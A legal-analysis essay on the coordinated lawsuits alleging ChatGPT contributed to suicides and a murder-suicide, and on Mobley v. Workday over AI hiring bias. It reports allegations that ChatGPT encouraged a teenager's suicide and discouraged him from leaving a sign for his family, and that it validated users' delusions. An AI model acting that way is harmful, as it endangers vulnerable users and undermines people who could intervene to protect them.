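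*Tate* left an exception for carelessness that causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Some of the other ChatGPT suits fit this exception fairly well. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The Raines' claims are based more on allegations that Adam became dependent on ChatGPT and that it encouraged him. A dependent teenager may still be able to resist an impulse, so the Raines would need psychiatric evidence about Adam's last weeks or a court willing to relax the *Tate* rule.

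The court in *Tate* was stricter with intentional wrongs. Someone who intends to cause serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even without proof of an uncontrollable impulse. The Raines accuse OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for the safety of vulnerable users, which can justify punitive damages but is not the same as intending to cause them serious distress.

Hospitals can also be liable when they fail to protect suicidal patients in their care. The Raines try to bring OpenAI closer to this category by alleging that it was in effect practising psychology without a licence. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on pastors who had counselled a 24-year-old man before he killed himself. OpenAI could argue that it had even less control over Adam than the pastors had over the man they counselled.

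The Raines' best argument is that Adam's suicide was the danger that made the design careless. If a company should guard against vulnerable users harming themselves, it makes little sense to excuse the company because a vulnerable user did so. OpenAI's rules on suicide and the alleged flags support this argument. The Raines can also distinguish *Nally* by arguing that ChatGPT made the danger worse, which is a stronger claim than that OpenAI failed to rescue Adam.

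The lawsuit alleges that Adam told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If a jury accepts that account, it could conclude that he had not firmly decided to end his life and that his family might have intervened.

Earlier cases about words and suicide had different outcomes. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit over a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. Osbourne recorded his songs for the public and knew nothing about that listener, whereas ChatGPT wrote replies to Adam individually and had allegedly stored his age. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide after he hesitated. That court accepted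 that words could cause a suicide, but Carter was a person who knew what she was urging, and the decision does not bind California judges.

### The law against aiding suicide

California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. Four of the other ChatGPT suits use this law to plead negligence per se, a rule that treats breaking a safety law as evidence of carelessness. They concern the deaths of Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti, according to the petition papers accompanying San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Shamblin's parents also cite the manslaughter statute.

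Under California's version of the rule, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law and the violation caused the injury. The law must also have been meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted reasonably.

Suicide is plainly the kind of harm this law was meant to prevent, but plaintiffs must also show that the defendant acted "deliberately". A chatbot has no legally recognised intent, so they must prove the intent of the people who designed or ran it. The *McCollum* court read the statute as requiring active and intentional participation in a particular suicide, which is hard to find in a design decision made for millions of users. California's AB 316 would not solve this, because it stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy but still leaves plaintiffs to prove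 that someone at the company meant to assist a suicide.

Proving a violation would not establish causation either, because the presumption concerns only carelessness. But that proof could still help the families, because legislators who punish people for encouraging suicide must have thought that encouragement can lead to it. This makes it harder for a defendant to call the death an independent act.

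The Raines use the statute differently, citing it in a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a court order refunds and changes to business practices, but not damages. If they won only on that claim, they could get Adam's subscription fees back and perhaps an injunction, but no compensation for his death.

### What chat logs can and cannot prove

The transcripts are unusually detailed evidence for a suicide case. They can show what Adam wrote, how ChatGPT replied and whether those replies followed OpenAI's rules. The moderation scores may show what OpenAI's software detected, but they don't establish that any employee knew about it. Discovery would have to establish whether the software produced those scores at the time of the conversations and whether anyone looked at them.

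The totals each side quotes prove much less. The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count probably includes many of the referrals OpenAI cites in its defence, since a reply that gives a suicide hotline's number also mentions suicide. A single reply can also contain both a referral and harmful advice. Jurors would have to read the exchanges to judge whether the referrals had any practical effect.

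The logs cannot establish what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, because they contain only what he chose to type. Other evidence would have to come from his medical records and the people who knew him. If he had suicidal thoughts for years beforehand, OpenAI has a stronger argument that he might have died anyway. But defendants in California can be liable for making an existing condition worse, so his history would not by itself defeat the claim.

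One user's chats also cannot establish whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide in general. In their amended complaint, the Raines quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. He extrapolated it from worldwide suicide figures and the share of the population that uses ChatGPT. The estimate is evidence that OpenAI could foresee such conversations, but it does not show whether they helped or harmed users. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot, or users of different versions.

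### From one case to 33

On November 6, 2025, two groups that litigate against technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits over ChatGPT. Later that month, the plaintiffs in those suits petitioned to have their cases and *Raine* coordinated before one judge. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over a murder-suicide. Because the Raines had sued first, waiting for the other cases would have delayed them the most.

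Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, when it covered twelve cases. The cases became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431), the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. They came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Murphy stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned. During the stay, the parties could not file discovery motions or continue to challenge the pleadings, but they still had to try to resolve existing disputes about discovery responses.

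By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. Unlike Adam, Mathias died after California's SB 243 took effect, but the law may not cover ChatGPT or a user in Lebanon.

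The court does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date. Megan Garcia got a ruling on her main legal theories seven months after she sued, while the Raines apparently still have none after more than fifteen months. Coordination has probably slowed their case, though it may save work across the 33 cases.

One of the main undecided issues is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, and a court that agreed could dismiss the strict liability claims. California courts have not settled the matter for social media. The National Law Review notes that in 2023 a state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge considered platforms' functions one by one. Accepting OpenAI's description would not decide the whole case, because providers of services can also be negligent, although another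 National Law Review article argues that it would.

Coordination makes a useful precedent more likely. Murphy designated California's First Appellate District to review the cases, and a published decision from that court would bind trial judges throughout the state. If the Raines settled, as Garcia did, 32 other suits could still produce such a decision.

### Related cases and the states' suits

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg in San Francisco refused to halt a separate suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams. Soelberg killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, published by The Answer San Diego, reports that his estate is suing in federal court, while First County Bank represents hers in the state case.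 Two courts may therefore have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the same deaths. The rule about suicide does not apply to Adams's death because her son killed her, but OpenAI can still argue that his crime was the superseding cause.

The same month, a court temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the woman who sued pleads negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. She alleges that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The order shows that existing law can sometimes quickly protect a person who is still in danger, though such protection doesn't help the families of people who have died. The order does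 not find OpenAI liable.

State governments can avoid much of the causation problem by suing for deception, because they can usually win by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that its product caused any particular death. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were allegedly harmful. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' suits could change how OpenAI markets and designs ChatGPT, but they would not decide what it owes the Raines.

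### What commentators conclude about new rights to sue

Legal commentators mostly expect the courts to decide these cases under existing law, though slowly. The National Law Review article identifies at least four unsettled threshold questions in the coordinated cases and predicts they will probably reach appeals courts before the end of the decade. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents several of the families, treats the alleged harm as an ordinary design problem, telling The San Francisco Focal that the companies had made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

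Some judges are less comfortable leaving the matter to the courts. At a 2026 event, the chief judge of the federal court for Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" on AI would leave judges to work out the rules, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

A statute could settle whether ChatGPT is a product, but families would still have to prove causation unless legislators changed that rule too. SB 243 leaves the rule in place. A legislature could presume that a company's breach contributed to a user's suicide unless the company proved otherwise. Even the European Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability, which it later withdrew, would only have let courts presume that a company's fault led to an AI system's output. A family would still have had to prove that the output led to the death.

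## Mobley v. Workday: whether a software vendor answers for hiring bias

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and he alleges that every application failed. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his account in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another came from Hewlett Packard, for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract role he held there.

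In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers that had rejected him. HR Brew's *Workday's AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting* quotes a lawyer who calls this "going for the head of the snake". Suing Workday also made sense as a matter of evidence. One employer's rejection proves almost nothing, because employers reject most applicants, but a hundred rejections from unrelated employers have little in common except the applicant and the software.

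Workday denies the claims. It says that its customers control their own hiring and that its tools look only at job qualifications, according to HR Dive.

### Software as an employer's agent

The federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability apply to employers and employment agencies. Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency, and Judge Lin dismissed that complaint in January 2024. Mobley had not alleged whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). An applicant is unlikely to know this before discovery. Lin let him amend the complaint, and he then also argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

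The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley. See and Tyman (2024), lawyers at the employer-side firm Seyfarth Shaw, used the word "novel" in their paper *Mobley v. Workday* to describe the theories of vendor liability that the EEOC supported.

On July 12, 2024, Lin accepted the agent theory. The federal statutes Mobley cited for this theory all define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Appeals courts in other regions had held that agents can be liable when employers hand them functions that employers traditionally perform. In one of those cases, an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin reasoned that the administrator could not have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Rejecting applicants is also a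 function employers traditionally perform, and the statutes do not distinguish between a person who does it and software that does.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for agents, nobody would be liable. Workday said Congress should fix any such gap. Lin replied that there was "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already included agents in the law.

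Lin's ruling does not cover all software. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly recommend some candidates and reject others. Lin has not yet decided the factual question of whether they do.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, could also still reject the agent theory on appeal. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), it refused to hold individual supervisors liable as their employer's agents. Lin held that Workday had raised its argument based on *Miller* too late, and that the case was partly about protecting individuals with limited resources. Her reading is persuasive, but the Ninth Circuit has not said whether it agrees.

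Mobley's other main theories failed:

- **Employment agency:** an agency finds candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.
- **Intentional discrimination:** knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to revive this claim if discovery produces evidence of intent.
- **Aiding and abetting under California law:** he had not identified any employer that discriminated, or alleged that Workday knew of it.

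That left the disparate impact claim, which does not require proof of intent. Lin found the claim plausible because of the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data.

### Why the applicants could sue together

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a standard "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". The only immediate effect of preliminary certification is that applicants receive notice of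 the suit and can join. After discovery, Workday can ask Lin to decertify the collective, and she would then examine the evidence much more closely.

Workday wanted a tougher test because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. Lin refused, partly because such a rule would encourage companies to withhold important documents until after the ruling.

The applicants were similar enough because of a single alleged policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Workday objected that they had different qualifications and that employers used different settings. Lin answered that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, is the same for everyone. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so even an unqualified applicant can seek an order changing the software. But each person's qualifications could matter for damages, so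 the group could win changes to Workday's tools while many of its members received no money.

Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept the group's size as a reason to withhold notice. The 1.1 billion figure overstates that size because it counts applications instead of people, and includes applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that never turned on the AI features.

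The suit now concerns three of those features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills it extracts from a job posting and an applicant's résumé, then gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening. Fetch searches past applicants and suggests some of them to recruiters. A "low" label could lead a recruiter to skip an application. Fetch could disadvantage people without any rejection, and those it doesn't suggest never learn that a search took place.

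Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. The legal researcher Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Lin added them to the collective in July 2025. Workday had argued that they were a separate product built on separate technology. Lin did not decide whether their different algorithms matter, leaving that question for the decertification stage.

### Age claims by applicants, and California law

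The age claim has a weakness the race claim does not. Title VII, the federal law on race and sex discrimination in employment, expressly mentions job applicants in its disparate-impact provisions, but the matching part of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act mentions only employees. The full federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta have both held that applicants cannot bring age claims based on disparate impact.

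On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that they can. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the age act. It also argued that a 2017 decision favouring applicants, from the same California district, no longer held because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling had ended courts' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Lin answered that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference and that courts may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, according to HR Dive (2026).

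An applicant who brought the age claim in Chicago or Atlanta would lose, and the Ninth Circuit could still side with the courts there. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Bussing, is therefore too relaxed in summing up the ruling as "not much, carry on" on the grounds that courts have allowed such claims for years. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, saying an appeal would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The parties may therefore litigate the age claim for years before an appeals court decides whether the law allows it. Congress could settle the matter by adding applicants to the relevant provision, a much smaller change than creating a new right to sue over AI.

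The plaintiffs also have claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed them in March because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and on June 22, 2026 Lin let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct on employers' behalf. The plaintiffs do not have to establish an employer's liability first.

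Workday objected that California was regulating hiring in other states. Lin replied that California can regulate wrongful conduct inside the state wherever the applicant lives. If higher courts agree, people across the country could use California law to sue any vendor that runs its screening from the state. The plaintiffs also allege age discrimination under California law, so they could continue with that claim even if their federal age claim failed.

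Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. Hughes alleges that screening tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a theory about Workday's own hiring and another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

### The fight over the class

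On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify a class action, which would cover applicants who have not joined the suit. They say the software puts applicants at a disadvantage if they are Black, female, disabled or over 40.

Workday's AI allegedly learns which applicants are desirable from data on an employer's current workforce, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If that workforce is mostly white, the system may learn to favour details that are more common on white applicants' résumés. It could do this without being told anyone's race, because a college such as Morehouse could indicate it. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way.

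Lin has already accepted part of the plaintiffs' case for suing together. In her 2025 order, she wrote that common evidence can show how the system works and whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms cause any disparity. But she was applying the lenient standard. To certify a class seeking damages, she would have to find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones.

Workday opposed the class on November 10, 2026 and asked Lin to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It says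 a court could decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

This resembles the argument that defeated a nationwide class of female employees in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Supreme Court found that local managers had discretion over the disputed pay and promotion decisions, so no common policy connected the claims. The Court also said that a biased test given to every applicant could support a class. Much therefore depends on whether Workday's features work like one test or like hundreds of separately configured ones.

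Workday also says "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined the case. According to its filings, the plaintiffs described the same outcomes in their declarations, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker evidence that the tools are fair than it seems. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejection or silence from almost any employer, whether or not its software is biased. A useful test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the employers that used the features.

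The comparison does hurt the plaintiffs in another way, because more than four-fifths of the employers in it had not enabled a challenged feature. A rejection sent through Workday is therefore poor evidence that its AI was involved. This also weakens the inference that Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's rejections. One person's applications share the same résumé, and a flaw in it could hurt all of them. A long run of rejections is therefore less surprising than it would be if the applications were independent. In that case, someone who sent 100 applications, each with a one in 13 chance of an offer, would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of getting none. Mobley's record was a good reason to allow discovery, but it is weak evidence of what caused the rejections.

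Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she decertifies the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and few could afford a statistical expert for a case over one job they didn't get.

### Proving what the software did

A rejected applicant usually sees only an email, which does not show whether the employer had enabled an AI feature, what score the applicant received or whether a recruiter looked at it. Workday hosts applicants' personal data, but its contracts with customers restrict its access to that data. At the 2025 hearing, Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with their consent, could retrieve scores from Candidate Skills Match. Most of the 15,000 may therefore lack evidence of being scored, as Workday points out, partly because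 it and its customers hold the records. The plaintiffs still have the burden of proof. In January 2026 they asked for six more months to prepare their class motion, saying that Workday had produced material late or incompletely, as Lin noted in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

Workday says the data from discovery contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. It says the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in their evidence, because the only claim certified so far is about age. Lin has suggested using graduation years and length of work experience instead. These would probably identify most applicants over 40, but they would misclassify people who graduated late and miss people who leave dates off their résumés, as older applicants sometimes do to avoid bias.

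Even complete scores would need careful analysis. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Stanford University research found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out some groups. For example, a tool might favour older applicants for one kind of job and reject them for another, so the combined figures would look balanced.

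*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, avoids much of this by seeking disclosure. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered personal information about applicants from third parties and ranked them by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background reports on job applicants, and on a similar California statute. Under the federal act, an employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining such a report and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can ask to see the file and dispute errors.

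The Eightfold plaintiffs have to show that a score is the kind of report these laws cover, but not that the scores disadvantaged any group. Eightfold could argue that the laws don't apply because it only supplies software for employers' own use. A win would let applicants see and correct what a vendor holds about them, but it would not require the vendor to make its rankings fairer. Applicants also could not detect a gap between groups from one person's file, though they might from thousands. Colorado's new law will let rejected applicants request similar data, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

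### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC took down its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. That April, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 declared a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies to deprioritise enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funding.

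None of this takes away Mobley's right to sue. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute or bind a judge in a private case. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and Chang argues that the agent theory is equally secure because it rests on the statute's wording and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". On that view, *Loper Bright* helps Mobley because it requires judges to interpret the statute themselves.

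The age claim is more vulnerable because Lin relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view that the age act protects applicants from disparate impact, and the agency could change that view. If it did, she could still rely on the 2017 decision and its reading of the statute, but Workday would have a better argument on appeal.

Private plaintiffs also lose the EEOC's practical help. The agency can investigate, demand an employer's records and sue at public expense, which matters most when applicants cannot see how a tool scored them. Private groups now do some of its work. AARP, which advocates for older Americans, has backed the applicants' right to bring age claims, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

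### How lawyers and scholars read the case

Chang thinks existing law can reach vendors like Workday. He would ask how much weight a tool carries in the hiring decision. The vendor would be an agent if recruiters almost always follow the tool's recommendations, even if they could ignore them, but not if they treat its output as one consideration among several. Regulations California adopted in 2025 use similar language, defining an agent to include someone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

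This is a sensible test of responsibility, but it could make group suits harder. Recruiters at one company may follow the rankings closely while those at another ignore them, which supports Workday's argument that agency varies from job to job. Chang also accepts that the theory does not cover a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves. In that case, applicants would have to sue the employer.

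Paul Lopez, an employment lawyer quoted in *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*, says liability will "ultimately" fall on employers, though they might have a claim against the vendor for defective software. Employer liability would compensate applicants who can identify a discriminatory employer, but it would not help much in Lin's hypothetical, where the employers do not know what the tool is doing.

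Bussing calls the suit a landmark case and says the plaintiffs' lawyers want to make new law. She suspects that Workday is trying to narrow the case so that it can settle "before it becomes actual law that will harm the business". She advises employers to check their hiring outcomes for each protected group, but admits that they may find problems. An employer worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to check. A legal duty to test these tools and keep the results would remove that choice and give applicants evidence that a right to sue does not provide by itself.
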